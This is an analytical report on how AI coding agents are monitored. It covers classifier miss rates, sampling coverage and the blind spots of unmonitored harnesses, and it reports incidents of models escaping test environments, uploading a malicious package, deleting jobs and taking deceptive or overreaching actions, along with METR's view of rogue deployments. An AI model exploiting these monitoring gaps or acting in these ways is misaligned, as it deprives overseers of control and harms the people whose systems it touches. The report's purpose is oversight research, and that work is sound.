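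Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the same model reassesses the action with written reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. If errors are independent, the first stage alone would almost always block at least one harmless action in a run of 50 tool calls. With both stages, the chance of a wrong block in such a run is about 18%.

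This improvement came with weaker detection. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% (about nine actions). The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. In one case, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

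Later tests give very different error rates, mainly because they used different actions.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's real traffic | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's 52 real cases | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 1,053 dangerous commands that human testers also judged | 11% | Not given |
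| 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% |

According to Anthropic figures relayed by hyrax.dev, a company blog, human testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 937. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. They were evidently not reviewing carefully, and many engineers don't review carefully by their fiftieth prompt either.

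The 81% comes from an experiment described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The tasks placed things the agent was allowed to touch next to similar things it was not allowed to touch. This makes the test much harder than ordinary work, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Claude Opus labelled which actions were wrong, and people checked the labels.

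Part of the problem in that experiment was the design of auto mode rather than the classifier's judgement. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without sending them to the classifier, since an engineer can inspect and undo them later. Based on the published rates, 51 of the 115 missed actions appear never to have reached the classifier. The edit that made the online shop charge its customers twice would also have gone through without being checked. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the actions that did reach it.

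A blocking classifier can tolerate more false alarms than an offline monitor because nobody has to read each one. When auto mode refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason and lets the agent try something safer. It stops to ask the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, and in an unattended run it ends the process instead.

Anthropic has since built a stricter blocking control for its own model evaluations, after models under test broke into real computer systems. The control is a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company's offline monitoring had mostly not covered evaluations. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar, the earliest of these incidents went undetected for about three months.

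### Monitors that depend on reasoning

The offline monitors at both companies read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. This helped with OpenAI's long-running model, which described what it was doing in its reasoning, but future models' reasoning may reveal less. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor.

How much detection a company would lose is uncertain. In Anthropic's tests of hidden side tasks, the monitor flagged 97% of attempts by agents that used extended thinking and 94% by agents that did not, so on those tasks it could catch most attempts from the actions alone. But misleading reasoning could affect a monitor differently from missing reasoning. An agent that explains a deletion as routine cleaning might persuade a monitor that would otherwise have flagged it.

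Anthropic's classifier for auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When Anthropic included them, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Without them, however, if a user asks an agent to cancel a job, the classifier can't distinguish a job identifier the agent looked up from one it made up.

A company's monitor is usually one of its own models, which might overlook misbehaviour by a similar model. Anthropic ran several small tests of situations in which a misaligned monitor might do this deliberately, and observed nothing concerning. It said the scenarios were probably not very realistic, and another of its models did most of the grading.

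A company can depend less on any one monitor by using a blocking classifier and an offline monitor that use different evidence. If the classifier stops 83 of 100 bad actions and the offline monitor flags 90% of the other 17, about two escape both. This estimate holds only if the two systems' errors are unrelated, and the 15 actions that the offline monitor flags will already have happened.

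## How much agent activity do the monitors miss?

Even an accurate monitor can't flag a run that never reaches it. An organisation therefore needs to know its monitors' error rates and their coverage, which is the share of agent activity they read. OpenAI has published a coverage figure close to 100%, while Anthropic's published figures range from all of one kind of traffic to 0.02% of another.

Custom workflows lower coverage because someone has to connect the monitor to each source of traces, and it is natural to start with the harness that most people use. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described its system as offline monitoring "of Claude Code use". An engineer who writes a short script that calls the model directly has built another harness. Unless the company monitors requests where they reach the model, the script's runs are unmonitored until someone connects it too. The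 engineer may never notice, since the script works just as well without a monitor. Subagents can also run unmonitored in a familiar harness, as happened with the one that deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster.

### The published figures

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from bespoke or local set-ups, and the company was working to close the gap. If the percentage applies to runs, about 20,000 went unmonitored for every 20 million monitored. If those 20,000 runs triggered moderate alerts at the same rate as the monitored ones, they would have produced about one alert. The number could be higher if bespoke and local set-ups are riskier than the rest.

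Anthropic's two monitors sample different kinds of traffic at different rates. thezvi and ai.rud.is give the same rates from the August 2026 Risk Report.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended thinking, from the most common agent harnesses | The agent's output only | All |
| Other output with extended thinking and signs of tool use | The agent's output only | 5% |
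| Exchanges in the most common coding harnesses where a tool call might have a real effect | Prompts and output | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompts and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitors cover most but not all internal users. Anthropic also leaves some non-coding use out of offline monitoring, although it logs most of that traffic.

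How much the monitors cover depends heavily on the harness. If an engineer moves a task from Claude Code, presumably one of the common harnesses, to a home-made script, the share that the first monitor reads could fall from 100% to 5%, and the share that the second monitor samples could fall from 25% to 0.2%. Anthropic can still sample the script's traffic because it runs the model and the requests pass through its own API. A company that buys access to a model and has no gateway might read none of such a script's traffic.

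These figures don't show that OpenAI's coverage is better, because Anthropic has not said how much of its traffic falls into each row. If nearly all its agents run in common harnesses, its overall coverage could be close to OpenAI's. However, the Anthropic monitor that covers all the traffic in the first row does not read the prompts, while OpenAI's monitor reads the whole session.

### What a sample can find

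If a monitor reads a random share *s* of runs, and *n* of the runs are bad, the chance that it reads at least one bad run is:

*P(at least one read) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ*

| Share read | Chance with 1 bad run | Chance with 10 | Chance with 100 | Bad runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% | 11 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | About 1,500 |
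| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | About 15,000 |

A monitor that samples 25% of traffic will soon read an example of a recurring fault. If the rate is 0.2%, one engineer's script could misbehave every working day for a year and the monitor would probably read none of those runs. Such a low rate also weakens Anthropic's argument that its monitors don't need to catch every attack because a misaligned model would probably attack again. At that rate, the model would have to attack about 1,500 times before the monitor had a 95% chance of reading at least one attempt.

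A monitor can read a bad run without flagging it. If it flags a share *d* of the bad runs it reads, *s* in the formula becomes *s × d*. Anthropic's monitor flagged 63% of hard cases that came after a long stretch of harmless activity. At that rate, the chance of flagging at least one of ten bad runs is 82% with 25% sampling, 27% with 5% and just over 1% with 0.2%. The second stage may then discard the alert.

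There can also be many bad runs even when a monitor finds none in its sample. Suppose a company's home-made scripts make a million runs, and the monitor reads 0.2% of them and finds nothing wrong. From those 2,000 clean runs, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.15% of all the runs are bad. But that means about 1,500 runs could still be bad, even if the monitor catches every bad run it reads.

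The calculation may be too pessimistic about long runs, because Anthropic appears to sample individual exchanges with the model. Each request normally contains the conversation so far, so a monitor that reads prompts could see a bad action by sampling any later exchange. At a 0.2% sampling rate, 50 later exchanges would raise the chance of reading the action to about 10%. This may partly explain why, according to ai.rud.is, roughly half of the tokens from agent harnesses reach the prompt-reading monitor at some point. But sampling later exchanges helps little if the run ends soon after the action, and the harness may already have replaced the early conversation with a summary.

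If Anthropic raised the 0.2% rate to 100%, its monitor would have to read 500 times as much of that traffic and would probably raise 500 times as many first-stage alerts, while its researchers read about 50 runs a week. Anthropic sensibly concentrates on tool calls that could do damage, but this works only if it can recognise those calls in advance. thezvi argues that every output should have some random chance of review, however harmless it looks. Even a small random sample would help a company estimate what its selection rules leave out.

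### Why the unread share may be riskier

A coverage of 99% sounds as though the monitor misses 1% of the trouble. That would be true only if bad runs were equally common everywhere. If *u* is the unread share of runs, and bad runs are *r* times as common there as in the rest, then:

*share of bad runs that nobody reads = u × r ÷ (u × r + 1 − u)*

| Unread share of runs | If bad runs are equally common there | If they are 10 times as common | If they are 100 times as common |
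|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 84% |

There are good reasons to expect *r* to be above one. Engineers often build their own set-up because the standard one doesn't suit the job, and an unusual job is more likely to involve sensitive systems or broad permissions. The home-made set-up may also lack the permission rules and hooks that come with the standard one. On Anthropic's cluster, the same subagents lacked both permission checks and monitoring. But many home-made scripts do routine jobs, such as summarising error messages every night, and are probably safer than the average coding run.

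No company has published its rate of bad runs by harness. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's search for cases in which models under test broke into real computer systems. An agent searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet. This turned up the three incidents that the company disclosed on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which nobody had noticed for about seven months.

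Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including other evaluations, training environments and subagent logs. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The four incidents comprised seven runs. Six of them were among the original 141,000 transcripts, about 0.03% of the larger set of 481 million. A random 0.2% sample of the larger set would have had only a 1.4% chance of including any of the seven. Incidents can evidently be concentrated in a very small share of transcripts, and the search succeeded because Anthropic knew what to look for.

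These conditions were extreme, though, because the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and their task was to attack something. An engineer's home-made script is unlikely to be thousands of times as risky as Claude Code. The search looked for break-ins over the internet, so it would not have found an agent that deleted a colleague's files.

Anthropic's monitoring was weak where these incidents occurred, especially in third parties' environments. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The blog ai.rud.is claims that all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. It gives no source, and the claim doesn't seem to fit the incident in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, which were not internal Anthropic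 traffic.

Even with full coverage, the monitors might still have missed some incidents. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, but its new offline monitors would have missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

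### METR's assessment of four companies

Most of what outsiders know about monitoring coverage comes from the companies themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a partial exception. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

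METR examined whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", the most extreme form of unreviewed activity, in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly robust. On motive, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

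According to METR, agents could not have hidden a large-scale rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company. But a company needs a reason to start investigating. Anthropic had one because of the missing jobs, whereas a small group of agents that damaged nothing might run for months without anyone looking for it. Monitoring coverage matters most before anyone is suspicious.

METR also found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality and METR's tests exposed weaknesses in them. The executive summary gives no coverage figure for any of the four companies, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's 99.9% is typical. METR chose not to invite comparisons between the companies.

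The terms of the assessment also mean that a lack of criticism of a company's coverage is not evidence that the coverage was good. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this explicitly only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It nevertheless stands by its conclusions, and no company had the right to approve the final text.

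### Eleven months without an alarm

A monitor can also stop working on traffic it is supposed to cover. The clearest published example is an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers, which ended in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant only for internal use disabled both the blocking and its records. The review system received nothing from the human feedback platforms in that time, which would have looked the same as if no one had made a dangerous request.

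When Anthropic finally had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had sent in that period, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous answers, as part of safety testing | 378 |
| Other conversations | 62 |

Staff read the 62 other conversations and a random 30 from the safety testing. They found a handful that could have both harmless and harmful uses, but nothing clearly concerning. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

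The safety testing alone accounts for about eight high-risk transcripts a week. The original classifiers might have flagged fewer than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but a count of zero every week should still have looked wrong. An alarm for too few alerts might have exposed the fault within the first month, and it is simple to build if the company knows roughly how many alerts to expect.

Anthropic published its February Risk Report while the classifiers were still off, and has since acknowledged that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It has raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". A company that calculates coverage from a list of its known systems will also overlook any system missing from the list, because the omission does not lower the percentage. OpenAI's 99.9% also depends on how completely the company counted its internal traffic.

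The Next Web quotes Anthropic's conclusion that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". One such issue has already come to light. thezvi reports that Anthropic misconfigured the filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misaligned behaviour out of its training data, so the transcripts were left in for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

The same thing could happen to a monitor for coding agents if a software update changed the format of the traces or broke the export. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends keeping the log on a separate switch from the blocking control, so turning off one leaves the other running. It also recommends regularly feeding the control an input known to break the rules.

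A company could start a harmless coding-agent run in each approved harness every morning, have it break a known rule, and check that an alert arrives. This would test both whether the run is connected to the monitor and whether the monitor recognises the violation. It would not find unlisted harnesses, but the session count at the company's model gateway might reveal them.

### Changes since August 2026

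Anthropic's monitoring coverage has grown considerably this year. In April, Anthropic said it hoped to improve coverage of its internal monitoring. On 31 August, it announced that offline monitoring now covered "most other forms" of internal frontier agent use, but it published no new sampling rates. The statement could mean that its monitors now read nearly everything, or that they read a small sample of many more kinds of traffic. For an engineer's home-made script, review could therefore be almost certain, or there could be a 2% chance of catching at least one of ten bad runs.

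The company has also added monitoring to its reinforcement learning environments, where models practise tasks and receive rewards. It paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a classifier for them, similar to the one that now blocks escape attempts in its evaluations. Most training has resumed, but at the end of August some environments were still paused, pending a manual review or a newer version of the classifier.

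Some agent activity happens on other organisations' computers, where Anthropic's monitors may not reach. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity continuously, and to end any run that goes out of scope. This should mean that less activity is missed, but Anthropic now depends on its partners to run those monitors properly.

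Anthropic's longer-term goal is a state it calls "eyes on everything". Under the plan, as thezvi quotes it, the company would keep central logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It plans to reach this state by the time its models cross its threshold for automating AI research. thezvi judges that Anthropic has made only marginal progress towards this and the related security goals.

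An outside investigation may test some of these claims. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR that runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the four incidents. Employees will be allowed to share confidential information with METR. Anthropic had already found the January incident while preparing the transcripts for METR.

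## Do organisations with these controls have fewer production failures?

The main datasets on ordinary firms don't show whether these controls go with fewer production failures, because none of them separates firms with agent telemetry and standard workflows from firms without. They do show that firms make far more changes with AI, but their results conflict on whether each change has become more likely to fail.

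### Rates and counts

Suppose a company deploys 1,000 changes a month, and 5% of them cause a failure. It then adopts coding agents and deploys 2,090 changes a month.

| | Before | After, with the same failure rate | After, with the same number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a month | 1,000 | 2,090 | 2,090 |
| Change failure rate | 5% | 5% | 2.4% |
| Failures a month | 50 | About 105 | 50 |

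If the failure rate stays the same, the company could truthfully report that its changes are no riskier than before, even though its customers see twice as many failures. To keep failures at 50, it has to cut the rate by more than half.

The failure rate also depends on what the company counts as one change. If a new workflow template requires agents to split every change in two, the same 105 failures are spread over 4,180 changes, and the rate halves to 2.5% even though no failures were prevented. To judge its controls, a company needs both the failure rate and the number of failures.

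### A company that doubled its output

The multiple of 2.09 comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company provided its GitHub history and logs of AI use, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026.

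The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew only by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company had therefore weakened one of its main controls, or at least replaced it with another. Yet the share of pull requests that developers merged drifted down only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) also fell a little. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures don't capture defects, incidents or poor maintainability.

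Revert rates miss many production failures. An engineer who finds a fault may write a repair instead of undoing the change, or switch the feature off with a setting. An unnoticed fault produces no revert, and neither does an agent that deletes a database directly, as happened at PocketOS. The rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the study estimates that each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests, which would cut the revert rate by about a fifth.

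After the mandate, pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. This measures who wrote the reverts, so it doesn't show whether AI-authored changes needed undoing less often. Engineers may simply prefer to undo bad changes by hand.

More worryingly, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for new features. Agents may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs, or developers may have been repairing faults that agents had just introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no data from the company's issue tracker. They found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, but that test misses fixes by colleagues and faults that take longer to appear.

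The automated reviewers may have made up for the lost human attention, human review may never have prevented many reverts, or reverts may be too crude a measure to show the damage. The company's AI logs don't show which explanation is right because they record how much each developer used the tools, not what the agents did.

### DORA's surveys

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has tried to identify the practices that help firms benefit from AI. Its annual report, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), draws on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative material.

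The survey relies on what people say about their own work. DORA's *Survey Questions* include, for example, how often respondents turned to AI when they had a problem to solve in the last three months. They also refer to ChatGPT's release as about 30 months earlier, so the answers date from around mid-2025. The share of AI-authored pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied rose most steeply after November 2025, so DORA's respondents were probably describing lighter use of agents.

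In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% fall in delivery stability, according to Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026), a vendor's summary. In 2025, the association with throughput turned positive, but the association with stability stayed negative. The analyst firm RedMonk quotes the 2025 estimate, which compares two people with the same traits, environment and processes. The one with higher AI adoption tends to report higher throughput and better code, but less stable delivery. People may well judge code when they write it, before they know how it behaves in production.

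Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, expects the instability to pass. According to TechTarget, he thinks firms under pressure to move faster will see throughput improve before stability does. This is a reasonable forecast, but two years of results have not yet confirmed it.

DORA's explanation for the instability comes closest to the claim that controls prevent failures. Google Cloud (2025) writes that a larger volume of changes leads to instability in firms without robust control systems, such as automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. A standard workflow could include all three. But these practices long predate coding agents, so the finding doesn't show what a trace of an agent's run or a shared skill would add.

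DORA also studied internal platforms, the shared tools and services that a firm's developers use to build and release software. These are probably the closest its research comes to a standard workflow. In *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, a personal summary of the report, Sev (2026) notes that 90% of organisations have adopted platform engineering. Sev also notes that a strong platform amplifies AI's benefit to the organisation's performance, which is a broader outcome than the number of failures.

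Sev also writes that small batches and strong version control protect against instability. But the benefits Sev lists for small batches are less friction and better product performance, neither of which measures failures. For version control, Sev argues that frequent commits and reliable rollbacks provide a safety net when AI-generated code breaks something. This is sensible, but a rollback shortens a failure that has already happened, so a company that improves its rollbacks might recover sooner from each failure and still have just as many.

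These are still DORA's most recent annual results. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-generierter Code verschiebt den Aufwand vom Schreiben zum Prüfen*, a German vendor's press text written after early June, describes the next annual report as still to come. DORA published a separate report on the financial return from AI in May 2026. Its message, according to the podcast notes in DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), is that AI scales a firm's problems if its engineering is poor.

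### Where the 2026 incident figures come from

TechRadar's *The visibility gap that's smuggling risk into AI code* (2026) reports a rise of almost 58% in monthly production incidents, which it attributes to data published in April. It also cites "a similar study from June" for the finding that the same volume of code changes now produces more than three times as many incidents. The article names neither source. It is an opinion piece by a vice-president at CloudBees, which sells software delivery tools.

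Both figures match Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which gives a 57.9% increase in monthly incidents and a 242.7% increase in incidents per pull request. The June study could be separate research, but its figures are too close to those in the Faros report to count as independent confirmation.

Faros used two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams on its own platform. For each team, it compared the two quarters of lowest AI adoption to the two of highest. The incidents came from companies' own incident management systems. Faros doesn't define an incident, so one company may have logged every slow page and another only complete outages. Faros required data from at least six companies for each measure, but it doesn't report how many companies the incident figures cover.

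The two incident figures are also hard to reconcile. If they described the same teams, taken together, the change in the number of pull requests would follow from them:

*new pull requests ÷ old pull requests = 1.579 ÷ 3.427 = 0.46*

The number of pull requests would have fallen by 54%. Yet Faros also reports that merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. Both could be true only if the number of developers had fallen by about 60%, which is very unlikely. The figures may come from different groups of teams, or Faros may have averaged the teams' percentage changes, which can give strange results. Two invented teams show how:

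| | Team A | Team B | Average of the two changes | Both teams counted together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 to 10 | 10 to 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Pull requests | 100 to 50 | 100 to 200 | +25% | +25% |
| Incidents per pull request | +100% | −50% | +25% | −20% |

The two teams together have the same number of incidents from more changes, yet the average makes changes look riskier. Faros doesn't explain how it combined its teams' figures, so the tripling deserves little weight.

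The 58% rise in monthly incidents is easier to believe, but it isn't adjusted for the amount of code changed. The average pull request grew by 51.3%, and the number of pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%, so each developer would be changing roughly 76% more lines. Incidents per changed line might even have fallen. This estimate combines averages in the same questionable way, so it shows only that more code might account for the whole rise in incidents. Faros plans to examine in a future edition whether the increase persists after adjusting for pull request size.

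The method has two other weaknesses. Most teams' high-adoption quarters presumably came later than their low-adoption ones, so the comparison also reflects other changes in between, such as in staff, products and the way companies record incidents. Faros also published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so a measure of failures that AI didn't affect would not appear in the report.

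Faros has a commercial interest in the result. It sells software that gives managers visibility into engineering work and control over it through "enforceable workflows and policy", and the report recommends much the same things. Yet incidents rose at the organisations in its data, which is awkward for that pitch because Faros writes that they already have visibility most of the industry lacks. Their telemetry covers tasks, pull requests and incidents but not agents' tool calls, so the data doesn't test whether traces of those calls help. The rise is consistent with the view that records alone don't prevent failures, and Faros also concludes that visibility is not enough.

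Faros and DORA disagree about whether good engineering practices protect an organisation from a decline in quality when it adopts AI. According to Faros, organisations with strong practices before AI declined as much as everyone else. It argues that surveys like DORA's miss this because developers feel more productive long before they notice the damage. The criticism is fair, but Faros gives no separate figures for strong and weak organisations in the text of its report, so readers can't check the comparison.

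The Faros data also provide little evidence about autonomous agents, because fewer than 1% of the pull requests came from agents acting without a person initiating the work. Most of the changes came from developers who used AI and submitted the result themselves.

Faros found that the number of pull requests merged without any review, by a person or an agent, rose by 31.3%. The evidence from public repositories is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Throughout the study period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may be due more to differences in who uses AI than to how reviewers treat the code.

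*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that merging agents' changes without review has become rarer in open-source projects, and that almost nobody does it in the median project. Projects that do skip review skip it for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests that maintainers decide what to review according to risk. Open-source maintainers often receive code from strangers, so they probably have more reason to check it than a colleague inside a company does.

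### The survey about enforcement

According to the TechRadar article, 93% of enterprise technology leaders have a formal process for reviewing and releasing AI-generated code, but only 56% say their organisation always enforces it. These figures come from a survey that the research agency TrendCandy ran for CloudBees. CloudBees' *81% of Enterprise Technology Leaders Report Production Failures from AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports a sample of 213 leaders and a margin of error of 8 percentage points, but doesn't define "formal process" or explain how TrendCandy recruited the respondents.

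CloudBees sells a product that applies consistent policy and auditable automation to software delivery, so a gap between policy and enforcement helps its sales. *CloudBees Survey Surfaces Increase in Production Issues Attributable to AI* (2026), a trade report, gives 93% as the share of respondents who see productivity gains from AI. Two survey questions may have produced the same percentage, or one of the articles may have confused the two questions.

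In CloudBees' survey, 56% of respondents said their organisation always enforces its process, and 81% reported an increase in production issues attributable to AI-generated code. The published summaries don't compare production issues between the leaders who report constant enforcement and the rest, which would have been useful evidence about controls. If both percentages refer to all respondents, at least 37% of respondents must belong to both groups, because the two figures add up to 137%. That means at least 66% of the leaders who report constant enforcement also report more production issues.

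| | Share reporting more issues if enforcement helps as much as the totals allow | Share reporting more issues if it does as much harm as they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Process always enforced | 66% | 100% |
| Process not always enforced | 100% | 57% |

The published totals fit both columns and everything between them. CloudBees could settle which is closer to the truth by publishing one more table.

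Even that table would rely on leaders' opinions. A chief technology officer may not know how often engineers bypass a process, or whether AI wrote the code behind a failure. The question about issues is also about their number, not their rate, and 67% of respondents reported a significant increase in code volume. If a company doubles its changes and its failure rate stays the same, its leaders will correctly report more issues.

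The TechRadar article also points out that 86% of the respondents claim full or high visibility into AI-generated code. A company might see every change clearly and still release twice as many faults, so high visibility can coexist with rising incidents, although the article argues that it can't.

### Why a simple comparison would mislead

Even if someone published failure rates for firms with and without these controls, the controls might not be the cause of any difference. As with instruction files, the firms with controls might simply be better run. Other firms add controls because something has gone wrong, as AWS did when it introduced mandatory peer review after the Kiro disruption. Comparing those firms with others would make the controls look harmful. The controls could also look too good in a before-and-after comparison, because an unusually bad month is often followed by a better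 one whatever the company does.

Better logging can also make an effective control look ineffective. For example, a company might have 100 failures a quarter and notice 60 of them. It then introduces telemetry and a standard workflow, which together reduce failures to 80. But the telemetry also helps the company notice 90% of failures instead of 60%, so it now records 72. Recorded failures have risen by 20% even though actual failures have fallen by 20%.

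Companies also rarely introduce a control on its own. One that adds a workflow template may change its model, train its staff and reorganise code review in the same quarter. He et al. faced this problem when measuring how three new models affected output. As a check, they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, when no model was released, and found an apparent effect as large as those of the real releases. Output was rising so quickly across the company that any date would have appeared to have an effect. A company that introduced telemetry that August could easily have credited telemetry with the increase.

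Research by He and colleagues, DORA, Faros and CloudBees does not establish whether these controls reduce production failures. None of them measured failures before and after firms introduced agent telemetry and standard workflows, and none assigned those controls at random. The before-and-after comparison published by mabl measured how often agents lost track of conventions. The controlled studies of instruction files and skills measured success on test tasks rather than production failures.

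### A staggered rollout

A company that plans to introduce the controls anyway can measure their effect by introducing them to different teams at different times. He et al. also used differences in timing to study AI adoption, but their developers chose when to start, and early adopters were already much more productive than the rest. A company can avoid that problem by choosing the order of teams at random.

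Take a company with 300 engineers in 60 teams of five. It draws lots to sort the teams into five groups of 12, and one more group starts using the controls every two months. In each period, the company compares the teams that have started with those still waiting:

*effect = (change in failure rate in teams that started) − (change in failure rate in teams still waiting)*

If the failure rate rises from 5% to 5.5% in the teams that started using the controls and from 5% to 7% in the teams still waiting for them, the controls have lowered it by 1.5 points. A before-and-after comparison of only the first group would have shown a half-point rise and made the controls look harmful.

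The company should plan to use only waiting teams for comparison, because teams that started earlier make a poor comparison if the controls are still improving their results. In a study by He and colleagues, the basic estimate was that AI adoption raised a developer's output by about 42%. When they compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, the estimate fell to between 14% and 18% and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Once the last group has started, the company will have no waiting teams left to compare, so it will learn little more.

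The company also has to stop better detection from distorting the result. It can record every team's runs from the first day, but let teams and monitors use a team's records only after that team's start date. The trial then measures the effect of using telemetry, while the company's ability to find failures stays the same. If staff learn of a serious danger in a waiting team, they should still intervene and count the event. People who don't know which teams have started should decide whether each event was a failure, using a definition fixed in advance.

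All the teams need the same permission modes during the trial, because if the teams with controls also gained more autonomy, harm from the autonomy could hide a benefit of the controls. Engineers may also copy a good template from a team that has already started, which would make the controls' effect look smaller than it is. The company should therefore log which template each run used. To measure the effect of each control separately, it could give half of each group the telemetry first and the other half the template first.

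Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 4% takes about 6,700 changes with the controls and 6,700 without, according to the earlier formula for comparing two failure rates. But if each team makes about 220 changes a month, with a correlation of 0.01 between changes from the same team, the company needs about 3.2 times as many, or 43,000 in total. A group of 300 engineers would produce these in a little over three months at the output that He and colleagues observed. A staggered design needs a more detailed calculation, but a trial of about a year should be long enough.

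No single company could measure the effect on rare disasters this way. If an agent destroys a production database once in every 100,000 changes, the trial would need about 9.4 million changes to show that the controls halve that rate, and the same 300 engineers would take almost 60 years to make them. The trial could instead count the times an agent tried to delete production storage or start a subagent in bypass mode. The records of all 60 teams would show these attempts even when nothing broke.

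## Must the controls come before autonomy, or can they follow it?

A staggered trial leaves some teams without the full controls for months, which is harder to accept if their agents are gaining autonomy during that time. How much harder depends on which controls are missing. Teams can't log a run after it has ended, and adding a sandbox won't restore a database that an agent has already deleted. Basic records and limits on access should therefore come before agents work unattended. Shared templates can probably wait, because engineers first have to find out what belongs in them.

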